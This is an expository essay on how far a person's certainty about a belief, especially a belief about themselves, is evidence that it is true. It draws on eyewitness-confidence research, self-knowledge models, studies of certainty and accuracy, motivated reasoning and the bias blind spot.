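The psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at Ypsilanti State Hospital in Michigan who each believed he was Jesus Christ. Rokeach had read about two women in a psychiatric hospital who both believed they were the Virgin Mary, one of whom recovered after talking with the other. He hoped confronting the men with each other's claims would weaken their delusions in the same way.

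It didn't. The men argued about who was holier and at one point came to blows. In the end, each explained the other two as mentally ill patients or as dead men operated by machines.

At most one of the three could be right. If they were equally sure and nothing else distinguished them, each had at most a one in three chance of being Christ. Each man also had first-hand evidence that someone can be completely sure he is Christ and be wrong, since he thought this was true of the other two, or at least of whichever he took to be ill. None of them concluded that he might be wrong in the same way.

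The real probability is far lower than one in three because of the base rate. If one person in 100,000 wrongly believed that they were Christ, and Christ himself would be sure to know, the likelihood ratio would be 100,000. But even if Christ were among the eight billion people now alive, we would expect about 80,000 people to be wrongly sure and only one to be rightly sure. A belief that was extremely improbable to begin with can remain improbable despite a high likelihood ratio.

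The case is limited evidence about other people. The men had paranoid schizophrenia, and three patients can't show how often ordinary people are sure of something false about themselves. Rokeach also tried to manipulate the men's beliefs with messages from invented characters, and he later apologised for interfering in their lives.

### What eyewitness confidence is worth

To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers need many people whose beliefs they can check, and eyewitness studies provide them. A witness who says how confident they are is judging their own memory, and the same rule applies even though a belief about who committed a crime isn't a self-belief.

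Police usually test a witness with a lineup, which contains a suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged crime, look at a lineup that may or may not include the culprit, and rate how confident they are in their answer. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) combined 15 experiments of this kind. Witnesses who picked the suspect with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 63.7% for those who picked the suspect with 0–20% confidence.

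Usually half of the lineups included the culprit, so these averages correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 33 for a confident identification and 1.8 for an unconfident one. Part of each ratio comes from the fact that the witness picked the suspect at all, but the difference between the ratios comes from confidence.

In real cases nobody knows for certain who is guilty, but the fillers are known to be innocent, so we can use them to estimate how often confident witnesses are wrong. In a study of lineups run by the Houston police, confident witnesses picked a suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There were five fillers for every suspect, so in a fair lineup witnesses should mistakenly pick an innocent suspect about a fifth as often as they pick a filler. That suggests about three mistakes among the 72, or 96% accuracy. Nora can't make this kind of estimate for herself, because she has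 no set of claims about her character, known to be false, that she could use to test how easily she becomes sure of false claims.

Confidence is this informative only under good conditions. Wixted and Wells list five: the lineup contains one suspect, the suspect doesn't stand out, the police warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, the officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is, and the witness states their confidence immediately. Violating even one can make confidence much less informative. In one experiment they cite, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When the suspect was the only person in the lineup with that feature, confident identifications were about 66% accurate, compared with about 86% in fair lineups.

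### What feedback and repetition do to confidence

When Jennifer Thompson first identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said "I think this is the guy". The police confirmed her choice, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident from the start. Wixted and Wells argue that the legal system made the key mistake by ignoring her initial doubt, which was good evidence in a way that her later certainty was not.

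Experiments show the same effect. Telling witnesses that they have picked the suspect makes them much more confident in mistaken identifications, and has less effect on correct ones. It also changes how confident they remember being before the feedback. In one study, most witnesses denied that the feedback had influenced them, but they were influenced as much as the others. So when someone says "I have always been sure of this about myself", later encouragement may have changed how sure they remember being.

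Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, report enough detail to calculate the likelihood ratios. They showed 1,565 people a staged assault by four men, followed by four lineups, two of which contained a culprit. After each answer, participants read either that they had done very well and agreed with most people, or that most people had given a different answer. The researchers assigned these messages at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants then rated their confidence. The table includes only those who picked the suspect, to isolate what confidence adds to the choice itself. In the table, "sure" means more than 70% confident.

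| Feedback | Sure, among those who were right | Sure, among those who were wrong | Ratio for being sure | Ratio for not being sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | 39% | 18% | 2.2 | 0.74 |
| Encouraging | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.79 |

This is very close to the pattern in the worked example. With encouragement, being sure is much weaker evidence, while not being sure is nearly as strong evidence as before. Encouragement seems to act much like a wish, making people surer whether or not they are right. But every group received feedback, so the figures only compare encouragement with discouragement and don't show the effect of either alone.

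Repeated testing can also create unfounded confidence. In *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) explain that a lineup leaves the witness with a memory of the suspect's face. At a later test, the face will seem more familiar even if the suspect is innocent, and the witness may conclude from this that they saw the suspect commit the crime. The researchers conclude that police and courts shouldn't ask a witness to identify the same suspect twice.

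*The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) adds an important qualification. In the usual repeated test, only the suspect appears both times. Lin and colleagues instead showed people an identical lineup twice, fillers included, one to five days apart. People still tended to stick to their first choice, but confident identifications remained highly accurate at the second test. This suggests that repetition does most harm when it makes one answer more familiar than the alternatives. Nora has done much the same by calling herself a good listener for fifteen years, since she has never spent as long rehearsing the case that she is a poor one.

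Real wrongful convictions fit this picture. BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a 2025 analysis by Wixted's team of more than 900 exonerations in which witnesses had misidentified the defendant in court. The team found reports of the first identification test for 208 of them. Only 18 of these mistaken witnesses (about 9%) had confidently picked the suspect at that point. The other 190 had been hesitant, chosen a filler, or said that the suspect wasn't there. These cases provide only half of a likelihood ratio, because we can't learn from them how many correct witnesses were confident at first.

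Not everyone agrees that initial confidence is so reliable. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, a pioneer of research on false memories, thinks that Wixted overstates the accuracy of memory. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, a December 2025 study that used immersive video to make the crime more realistic, found that high confidence did not predict accuracy in children or adults. It suggests that people may not take into account how poor their view was. However, 90% of the experts in a recent survey agreed that confidence can be informative if the police follow best practice and ask for it immediately. On balance, confidence at a first, fair test usually seems to be good evidence, but the 97% figure may not hold in every setting. The claim that confidence is unreliable after feedback is much less controversial.

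Self-beliefs rarely get anything like a first, fair test. Nobody wrote down how sure Nora was before anyone had complimented her on her listening.

### Knowing how well you know yourself

Confidence is useful at a first identification because witnesses with weak memories tend to realise it. In *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior*, Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of what happens when people have or lack similar insight into how well they know themselves.

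In the model, a person who answers a survey question about a trait has an imperfect impression of their own level, *x*. They also know the average level in the population, *m*. If they want to be as accurate as possible, the best answer is a weighted average of the two:

*answer = (m + τx) ÷ (1 + τ)*

τ (tau) stands for self-knowledge, meaning how precise a person's impression of themselves is compared with how much people vary. Suppose the average person scores 6 out of 10 for patience, and someone has the impression that they are a 9. If they know themselves well, with a τ of 4, they should answer 8.4. If they know themselves badly, with a τ of 0.25, they should answer 6.6, because their impression could easily be wrong and most people are near the average.

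In the basic model, people know their own τ. Those with little self-knowledge stay close to the average, so an answer far from it is a sign of self-knowledge. Falk and colleagues then let people be over- or underconfident. Someone whose τ is 0.25 but who believes it is 4 will answer 8.4, just like the person who knows themselves well. How far people's answers depart from the average then depends on how well they *think* they know themselves. This may be one reason DeMarree and Bobrowski found that people who were more certain about their traits also rated themselves more extremely.

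The researchers solve this by asking each person about several traits more than once. For each person, they divide how much the answers vary across traits by how much answers to the same question vary over time. In the model this ratio equals τ, and overconfidence doesn't change the ratio because it increases both kinds of variation by the same factor. Consistency alone would be misleading, because a person who knows nothing about themselves and always gives the average is as consistent as someone who knows themselves perfectly.

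To test the model on a question with a known answer, the researchers paid people to estimate the number of dots in 60 images. As the model predicts, those who saw each image for half a second gave answers closer to the average than those who had 7.5 seconds and a clearer view. In a separate survey, the researchers estimated people's self-knowledge from two rounds of a fifteen-item personality questionnaire. People's ratings of their own altruism explained 13% of the variation in a measure of altruistic behaviour across the whole sample, and 36% among those with high estimated self-knowledge. The method therefore seems to identify people whose self-descriptions are more informative, without asking them how sure they are.

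The method works less well when people's wishes bias their answers. The model assumes that people's errors about themselves are random and would cancel out over many answers. Falk and colleagues show that the ratio still measures τ when the desire to give a respectable answer takes certain forms. But if a wish made Nora overrate her patience by two points every time, her answers would be consistent and repeated questions would not expose the error. To detect it, someone would have to compare her answers with how patient she actually is.

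## What studies of certainty and accuracy have found

Psychologists have tested whether people who are more certain of who they are also see themselves more accurately. Some studies found a clear positive relationship and others found almost none, partly because researchers judged accuracy by different standards.

### Studies in which surer people were more accurate

The psychologists Lewandowski and Nardone ran three studies of undergraduates. They measured self-concept clarity, and predicted that students with a clearer view of themselves would also have a more accurate one. In the first two studies, each student was rated by themselves and by the person who knew them best at school. Students with clearer self-concepts agreed more closely with these informants about easily observed traits in the first study, and about the "Big Five" (broad personality dimensions such as extraversion and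 conscientiousness) and related behaviour in the second.

In the third study, which used no informants, students predicted how they would behave on a laboratory task and then did it. Students with clearer self-concepts predicted their behaviour more accurately. In a sample of about 70, this difference in accuracy explained 8% of the variation in behaviour, a modest effect.

Lewandowski and Nardone mostly used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. With two-tailed tests, the second study's results for extraversion and conscientiousness would have narrowly missed the usual threshold. The other results would still have been significant, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on the choice of test.

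A bigger limitation is that clarity is only weakly related to certainty about particular beliefs. The three studies suggest that people with a settled view of themselves describe themselves somewhat more accurately, but they don't suggest that Nora is right about the belief she is surest of.

Other research measured certainty about specific beliefs. In a 1984 experiment that DeMarree and colleagues describe, Swann and Ely asked people whether they were introverts or extraverts and how certain they were. Independent coders then rated their behaviour. People who were more certain behaved more in line with their self-descriptions, even when the situation gave them competing cues about how to behave. Pelham and Swann similarly reported in 1994 that when people were more certain of a self-belief, such as one about their academic competence or personality, ratings by people who knew them matched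 it more closely. There are related findings for roommates, mothers and acquaintances.

DeMarree's research group found that personality questionnaires also predict behaviour better when people are certain of their answers. One questionnaire measured how inclined people are to form opinions. People who score high on it tend to avoid the "no opinion" option in surveys, and the scores predicted this better the more certain people were of their answers. Across several such questionnaires, scores predicted the behaviour of people who were certain of their answers but not of people who were less certain.

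The largest body of evidence concerns attitudes. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies of whether people's attitudes predicted their later behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38. According to DeMarree and colleagues, the correlation was 0.47 for attitudes held with high certainty and 0.08 for those held with low certainty. Attitudes held with high certainty therefore accounted for about 22% of the variation in behaviour (0.47 squared), and those held with low certainty accounted for less than 1%.

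This is the strongest evidence that certainty is informative, but it has two weaknesses. First, being in favour of recycling is an attitude to recycling and only indirectly a belief about oneself, although "I care about recycling" comes close to being both. Second, some studies measured behaviour by asking people what they had done, and Kraus found higher correlations in those studies. Someone who says they care about recycling and later says they recycled may be consistent without having recycled.

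Certainty was only one of several features that went with better prediction. Others included direct experience of the thing in question and a stable attitude towards it. Direct experience may make people surer, in which case the experience, rather than the certainty, would explain why their attitudes predict their behaviour. An onlooker who can observe only the certainty could still use it as evidence that a person's attitude will predict their behaviour.

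### How people can agree without being right

Studies that rely on informants assume that the informant's view is independent of the participant's, but a roommate who has heard a participant call herself a good listener may have believed her. A participant who is unsure how well she listens probably says less about it, so her roommate forms their own opinion. Certainty could then increase agreement between participants and informants without increasing accuracy.

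McNulty and Swann (1994), in *Identity Negotiation in Roommate Relationships*, found evidence of this kind of influence in two studies of new college roommates, one with 69 pairs and one with 95. Students' views of themselves at the start predicted how their roommates' opinions of them later changed. Roommates' early opinions also predicted changes in how students saw themselves, though few pairs showed both effects. Both effects occurred for unflattering views as well as flattering ones. So when Nora and her roommate agree at the end of a year, either may have persuaded the other. Or Nora may have behaved in ways that showed her roommate what she was like, in which case their agreement would be a sign of accuracy.

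People also partly choose their informants. In a field study of students, *Who Wants Out When the Going Gets Good?* (2002) found that only those who were certain of their view of themselves, or considered it important, preferred roommates who confirmed it. Over time, people who are certain may therefore end up with informants who agree with them.

The same problem affects evidence about identity beliefs. *Self-Peer Agreement as a Function of Two Kinds of Trait Relevance* (1994) reports that people and their peers agreed more about traits the person considered central to their identity, and less about traits the person thought mattered for being liked. The study's explanation is that people act on their real dispositions when a trait is central to who they are, and do what the situation demands when they want to be liked. This is plausible, but people may also talk most about these central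 traits, which would produce agreement as well.

Coders who have never met the participant, like those in Swann and Ely's experiment, avoid this problem because they haven't heard the self-description before. But people may still act to match what they have said about themselves. Someone who has just told a researcher that she is an extravert has a reason to be talkative for the next half hour, and the surer she was, the stronger the reason may be. Lewandowski and Nardone's laboratory task has the same weakness, since students made a prediction and then had the chance to make it come true. If people always acted to match their self-descriptions, those descriptions would be accurate, whatever the reason, but an hour in a laboratory isn't long enough to show whether they do.

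### Being sure about someone else

The best-known evidence against treating certainty as a sign of accuracy comes from Swann and Gill's *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception* (1997). They studied dating couples who did not live together. One partner in each couple answered four questionnaires about themselves. The other predicted those answers and rated their confidence in the predictions from 0 to 100%. If confidence were a good guide to accuracy, the more confident partners should have made better predictions.

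| Questionnaire | Number of couples | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 46 | 0.17 |
| Abilities and attributes, such as intelligence and athleticism | 57 | −0.09 |
| Activities the partner enjoys | 57 | 0.16 |
| Self-esteem | 57 | 0.53 |

Only the correlation for self-esteem was statistically significant. With so few couples, the study could have missed a modest relationship on the other three questionnaires, but a strong one is unlikely. People were also much too confident overall. On the 37 questions about activities, they thought they had matched their partner's answer exactly on about 22, but they had done so on only about 11. They would have matched about five by chance.

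Couples who felt more involved in their relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires. They were generally no more accurate, though a second way of scoring the predictions showed that they knew more about which activities their partner enjoyed.

A follow-up with 40 college roommates who had been strangers before the semester gave a similar result. Over six weeks, their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%, while their accuracy barely changed. At the end, confidence was again unrelated to accuracy on three of the four questionnaires, but on the fourth, which measured self-esteem, the two had a correlation of 0.40.

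Even on self-esteem, the exception, confident roommates may have known little about the particular person they lived with. Swann and Gill also compared each roommate's self-esteem predictions with the answers of randomly chosen students, and these matched the strangers' answers almost as well as the actual roommate's. The predictions were accurate mainly because students tend to answer such questions in similar ways.

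Swann and Gill proposed that richer impressions make people more confident, as Gill and colleagues did in their experiments with strangers. They tested part of this explanation with 55 people in dating relationships, who each spent five minutes describing their partner. Judges rated how much the descriptions contained and how well they fitted together, and a computer timed how quickly people predicted their partner's answers. People in longer and more involved relationships tended to have richer impressions, and people with richer impressions tended to be more confident. The study didn't measure accuracy.

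All of these beliefs were about another person, so the results may not apply to beliefs about oneself. People have far more information about themselves than about a partner, which could make them more accurate about themselves or only more confident. Accuracy here also meant matching the other person's own answers, which may have been wrong.

### How accurate people are about their abilities

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of how accurately people judge their own abilities. The average correlation between how people rated an ability and how well they performed was 0.29, so self-ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in performance. The correlations ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as reading other people's expressions, to 0.63 for competence in a language.

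These studies measured what people believed about their abilities, not how sure they were. They still matter because they show how accurate ordinary self-beliefs are before certainty is considered, and which kinds deserve more trust.

| Comparison | Average correlations |
|---|---|
| Specific skills vs. broad abilities | 0.28 vs. 0.18 |
| Objective tests vs. performance judged by other people | 0.30 vs. 0.22 |
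| Familiar tasks vs. unfamiliar tasks | 0.32 vs. 0.26 |
| Simple tasks vs. highly complex tasks | 0.32 vs. 0.20 |
| Self-rating after the task vs. before it | 0.29 vs. 0.27 |

Some of these comparisons rest on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The pattern still makes sense. A language learner finds out several times an hour whether people have understood them, while someone who misreads a face usually doesn't find out. Broad abilities also leave more room than specific skills for choosing a flattering definition. Someone who is good at swimming but very bad at football can call themselves athletic by thinking only of swimming.

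More surprisingly, people judged themselves hardly any more accurately after doing a task than before it. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's existing beliefs about their ability affect how the task feels to them. Those who think they are bad at something find it harder than those who think they are good at it, even when they do equally well.

Listening is a broad, complex social skill on which Nora gets little honest feedback, so her belief that she is good at it resembles the beliefs at the bottom of Zell and Krizan's range. In *A Robust Negative Relationship Between Self-Reports of Social Skills and Performance Measures*, Heck, Brown and Chabris found that people who claimed more social skill actually did worse on tests of social intelligence, first in an exploratory study and then in a preregistered replication. They point out that people define social skill differently, so some low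 scorers may have been good at something the tests didn't measure.

A correlation shows whether people who rate themselves higher also perform better, but not whether people overrate themselves. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation could still be perfect. Competitive chess players have official ratings based on their results, which can be compared with how strong they think they are. Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence* describes research in which most players thought they were stronger than their ratings indicated. They still thought so months later, after their ratings had been updated. The weaker players were the most overconfident.

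### Comparing people and comparing beliefs

Most of these studies tested whether people who are surer than others are also more accurate. Nora may instead want to know whether the beliefs she is surest of are more likely to be true than her other beliefs about herself.

People's certainty can indicate which of their own beliefs are true even when surer people are no more accurate than others. Suppose Nora is 90% sure that she is a good listener and 70% sure that she is punctual, while her sister is 60% and 40% sure of the same things about herself. Both are good listeners, and both are always late. Each sister is surer of the belief that is true, so each could use her own certainty as a guide. Yet Nora is surer than her sister of both beliefs and no more accurate. A researcher who compared the two women's average certainty with their overall accuracy would conclude that certainty is no guide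 to accuracy.

Swann and Gill's correlations also compared different people. In the study of couples, they asked people how confident they were in individual answers or small groups of answers, then averaged each person's ratings for each questionnaire. Confident people knew their partners little better than hesitant people did, but these averages don't show whether a given person was right more often on the answers they felt surest about.

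Research on general knowledge suggests when people's certainty can distinguish their true beliefs from their false ones. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments in which people chose between two answers to each question and said how confident they were. Greater confidence went with being right on questions that most people answered correctly, but with being wrong on questions that most people answered wrongly. Koriat argues that confidence usually seems trustworthy because people are adapted to the world they live in, so most ordinary questions are ones that most people get right.

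These findings can't be applied directly to self-beliefs, because a general-knowledge question has the same right answer for everybody and "Am I a good listener?" does not. If the same pattern holds, then on questions where people's memories and feelings usually mislead them, a person might do better to trust the beliefs they are less sure of.

Testing this would require checking many of one person's self-beliefs one by one. Baker (2010), in *Calibration Analysis Within the Cognitive and Personality Domains*, identifies the main obstacle, which is that a person's standing on a trait can't be checked against a perfect criterion the way an answer to a quiz question can.

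### Whether people know how accurate they are

Some studies have instead asked people directly about their own accuracy or bias, with mixed results. In *Do we know the first impressions we make?*, Carlson, Furr and Vazire (2010) found that people had some idea of which traits a new acquaintance saw as typical of them, and that those who were more confident about this were also more accurate. WashU's *Confidence is key to gauging impressions we make* quotes Carlson saying such people "have a good internal gauge". Their confidence was about how another person saw them, and they had just watched that person react.

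People can also have some insight into their biases. Bollich, Rogers and Vazire (2015), in *Knowing More Than We Can Tell*, compared the self-ratings of 130 people with their reputations. People who saw themselves more favourably than others saw them tended to say they were positively biased, and those who saw themselves less favourably tended to say they were negatively biased. *Self-knowledge of perceiver effects* found, in samples of 303 and 156 people, that participants knew whether they tended to see others more or less positively than most people do.

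These results suggest that asking people whether they see themselves too favourably can reveal something that asking how sure they are does not. People who admit that a belief about themselves is biased may still hold it because they know others think less of them but trust their own judgement more, or because they know they tend to flatter themselves but not by how much. Reputation is also an imperfect standard, so some of the people who seemed biased may have been right.

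Other research has found much less insight. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments in which people predicted their own and other people's behaviour. Over more than 10,000 judgements, they were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Certainty could still be useful despite this overconfidence. If people who said they were 90% sure were right 78% of the time, and those who said 70% were right 58% of the time, the surer predictions would still be more accurate.

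*Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* (2024) found that people who judged strangers' personalities from their faces weren't accurate, couldn't tell when they were accurate, and mostly overestimated how well they had done. A face provides almost no information about personality, so there may have been little accuracy for them to detect.

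The recent studies by Falk and colleagues and by Morris, Carlson and colleagues come close to this question but don't settle it. Falk's team didn't use people's certainty to identify those who knew themselves well. Morris and Carlson's team asked people only about their insight in general, which didn't predict accuracy. Neither team asked people which of their beliefs about their character were accurate.

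### What the correlations imply about likelihood ratios

A correlation can be converted into an approximate likelihood ratio. Suppose that self-ratings and actual standing on a trait both follow a bell curve, and take someone whose self-rating is in the top half of all self-ratings. If *r* is the correlation, the chance that this person is also in the top half on the trait itself is:

*chance = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π*

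The odds of being in the top half start at 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is this chance divided by the chance of being in the bottom half. A correlation of 0.29 gives a chance of 59%, so the ratio is 59 ÷ 41, or about 1.5. More extreme self-ratings are stronger evidence, so the last column gives the ratio for someone whose self-rating is higher than 93% of people's.

| Belief | Correlation | Chance of being in the top half | Ratio for a top-half self-rating | Ratio for a very high self-rating |
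|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes held with low certainty | 0.08 | 53% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 53% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Abilities on average | 0.29 | 59% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Attitudes held with high certainty | 0.47 | 66% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Competence in a language | 0.63 | 72% | 2.5 | 7.9 |

Only the two rows for attitudes show what certainty adds. They suggest that a very high self-rating is evidence about three times as strong when the person is certain of it. If beliefs about partners are a better model for beliefs about oneself than attitudes are, certainty may add almost nothing. The ratio can also fall below 1, as it would for the people in Heck and colleagues' studies who claimed good social skills.

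These figures probably understate people's accuracy somewhat, because tests and ratings contain errors. Correcting for these errors in ten meta-analyses raised the average correlation between self-rated and actual ability from 0.27 to 0.35, which raises the ratio for a top-half self-rating from 1.4 to 1.6. But when informants have adopted the person's view of themselves, the correlation will overstate accuracy.

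For most beliefs about traits and abilities, the evidence is compatible with ratios from slightly below 1 to about 4. Higher ratios are plausible for concrete skills on which people get constant feedback. By comparison, the ratio for a confident eyewitness at a first, fair lineup was about 33. If half of all people are good listeners, a ratio of 4 would raise the probability that Nora is a good listener from 50% to 80%, and a ratio of 1.1 would raise it to 52%.

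## Why a stake in a self-belief lowers its credibility

When a job applicant calls herself reliable, the interviewer gives the remark little weight, because an unreliable applicant would say the same. People seldom apply this reasoning to their private beliefs about themselves. But most people would like to be honest, so they have a stake in believing that they are, even when they have no one else to convince.

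The argument for discounting conviction of this kind runs as follows:

1. The person wants the belief to be true.
2. This wish affects which evidence they look for, notice and remember.
3. They can't detect the effect by looking inward.
4. They would therefore hold the belief almost as firmly if it were false.
5. So the fact that they hold it firmly is only weak evidence that it is true.

The conclusion is about how much a person's firmness counts as evidence. It leaves open whether the belief is true and whether other evidence supports it. The examples about Nora's wish to be a good listener assumed that wishes can make people surer, so the argument still needs evidence that they do.

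### How wishes affect the evidence

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) proposed that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still get there by reasoning. The wish affects which memories and rules of inference they use and how they evaluate what they find. But what they can believe is limited, because someone who has failed six driving tests, for example, will struggle to find a justification for thinking they are a gifted driver that seems reasonable to them.

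Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested this idea on self-beliefs in 1990. They led some students to think that extraverts do better academically and others to think that introverts do, then asked them to recall their past behaviour. Students tended to recall examples of the favoured trait first, and they recalled them more quickly. The researchers had assigned the two messages at random, so differences in the students' real pasts can't explain the result. The need for a justification also limited how much the students' self-beliefs changed. Extraverts who heard that introversion was better came to see themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts.

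Wishes also affect how carefully people check a result. In 1992 Ditto and Lopez gave students a strip of paper to dip in their saliva, supposedly to test for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary yellow paper and never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test. It is sensible to check bad news carefully, but people who check *only* bad news catch the errors that count against them and keep the errors in their favour. Nora does this if she goes back over a conversation only when a friend leaves looking annoyed, and usually concludes that the friend was tired.

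People can hold a flattering belief about a vague trait without remembering selectively. A swimmer, for example, can consider themselves athletic by thinking only of swimming. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people define good traits in terms of qualities they have. If Nora thinks listening is mainly about remembering and her sister thinks it is about not interrupting, each could describe her own behaviour correctly and conclude that she is the better listener.

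People can also protect a belief about themselves by avoiding information that might contradict it. *(Don't) Tell Me More About Myself* (Burghart et al., 2025) reviews cases of this "willful ignorance of self-related feedback". In one experiment, Eil and Rao (2011) ranked participants by intelligence or by how attractive other people found them, gave them partial information about their rank, and then offered to tell them their exact rank. People who expected a low rank were willing to pay not to know. Participants also gave good news more weight than bad news when revising their beliefs, though later experiments haven't always found this.

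A related kind of avoidance lets people keep thinking well of themselves while acting selfishly. In a typical experiment, someone chooses between two payments and can find out, at no cost, which choice would hurt another participant. Simply Psychology's *Choosing Not to Know May Undermine Altruism* describes a meta-analysis of 22 such studies with more than 6,500 participants. Nearly 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the consequences were clear. Some may only have been in a hurry. But people who don't look never see themselves knowingly take money at another person's expense, so they miss that evidence about their own generosity.

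### Thinking oneself more moral than average

If wishes affect self-beliefs in these ways, people should overrate themselves on traits they want, and moral traits are among the most wanted. Tappin and McKay (2017) asked 270 adults to rate themselves and the average person on thirty traits. Nearly all of them rated themselves as more moral than average, and they seemed to inflate their moral qualities more than their sociability or competence.

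Sedikides and colleagues put similar questions to 79 prisoners in England. The prisoners rated themselves as kinder, more honest and more trustworthy than both the average prisoner and the average member of the public. The one exception was being law-abiding, on which they rated themselves only equal to the public. A criminal conviction is about as clear as evidence about character gets, yet it seems to have lowered the prisoners' opinion of themselves only on the trait most directly related to it.

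Such results don't prove that any particular person is wrong. Most people can be more honest than average if a few extremely dishonest people pull the average down. People may also mean different things by "honest", or may be right about themselves and too cynical about everyone else. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes an experiment by Epley and Dunning that helps decide between these explanations. Students predicted how they and their peers would respond to a campus charity drive. They expected self-interest to affect their peers considerably and themselves very little. Their predictions were generally accurate for their peers but not for themselves.

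The largest body of evidence on personality, however, is a meta-analysis by Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly covering 152 samples and 33,033 people. It found that, across the Big Five traits, people described themselves on average no more favourably than people who knew them did. Only strangers gave moderately less favourable ratings, which suggests that people are hard on those they don't know.

The two sets of results can be reconciled if friends and relatives make the same mistake because they also have a stake in thinking well of the person. The Big Five traits are also broader than honesty or fairness, and many people don't much mind how extraverted they are, for example. An average difference of zero could also come from some people overrating themselves while others underrate themselves. Some people with a low opinion of themselves even seek confirmation of it. Still, the meta-analysis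 is good reason not to assume that people's self-descriptions are generally inflated. Whether to discount a belief depends on whether the person wants it to be true, and they may well not if they care little about the trait.

### Why looking inward doesn't reveal the bias

Most people accept that wishes can distort judgement, but they tend to think it happens more to others. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. Pronin and colleagues attribute it partly to what they call the introspection illusion, people's misplaced faith in what they find by looking inward. When people wonder whether their own judgement was biased, they search their thoughts for signs of bias. Because the processes that produce bias are mostly unconscious, they find only their reasons for the judgement, which look sound. They can't search someone else's thoughts, so they assess that person's bias by the circumstances,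 such as what the person stood to gain.

*Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, 2005) tested this account on beliefs about traits. The study asked 127 students to judge how far the wish to look good might affect people's ratings of their own intelligence, ethics, realism and likability. Some students considered ratings they had just given themselves, some considered another student's actual self-ratings, and the rest considered self-ratings that they or another student might give. Students saw the least bias in the ratings they had just given themselves. They also reported relying more on introspection when judging themselves, and more on general ideas about human behavior when judging others.

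Students thought another student's ratings were more biased the further they departed from what people expected of the average student, with a correlation of 0.39. For their own ratings, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.09. A student who had rated herself near the top on everything did not take this as a sign that she might have flattered herself, although she would probably have suspected it of someone else.

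People are more willing to say that they are biased in general than that they were biased just now, so "I know I have my biases" is a fairly easy admission. Pronin, Lin and Ross had people rate themselves, immediately told them about the better-than-average effect, and then asked how accurate their ratings had been. Most of those who had rated themselves above average said their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

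A visible stake doesn't necessarily make people more suspicious of themselves. Ehrlinger and colleagues approached students at campus events about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and asked whether a Jewish, Arab or Muslim background was more likely to illuminate a person's view of it or to bias it. Students thought their own background was less biasing than the other side's. In a second study, varsity athletes and players in the less formal intramural leagues considered whether their university should open a varsity-only weight room to intramural players. Each group thought that being one of its own athletes would help a committee member see the issue clearly and that being one of the other group's would get in the way.

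Both sides may have been partly right, since a stake often comes with knowledge, and people who use a weight room know things about it that others don't. But people seem to notice the knowledge in their own case and the bias in their opponent's, so feeling that you have special insight is poor evidence that your knowledge outweighs your bias.

Doctors, who have professional reasons to be objective, show a similar pattern. In *Of Principles and Pens*, Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) surveyed 117 trainee doctors at a university hospital about gifts and other promotions from drug companies, and 105 replied. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, reports that 39% thought promotions influenced their own prescribing and 84% thought they influenced other physicians'. Both answers could be right if promotions influence many physicians but not those in this programme. However, each doctor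 in the programme is one of the "other physicians" to the rest, so it would be surprising if most of them were exempt. The survey didn't look at what the doctors prescribed. DeJong and colleagues later found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a company prescribed more of the drug it was promoting, though doctors who already liked the drug may have been more likely to accept the meal.

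The bias blind spot is a reliable finding. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, replicated it in preregistered experiments with 969 people. It is less certain that reliance on introspection explains it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, also found the blind spot among 1,057 people, but their participants reported relying more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves. Those who leaned towards introspection when judging themselves had only slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.11.

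Mandel and colleagues think the wording of the questions may cause much of the effect. Participants usually read that people in general show a certain bias, and then rate how much the average person shows it. Disagreeing with what they have just read would be odd, but they can still consider themselves an exception. In the second experiment, most participants rated even their own bias above the middle of the scale.

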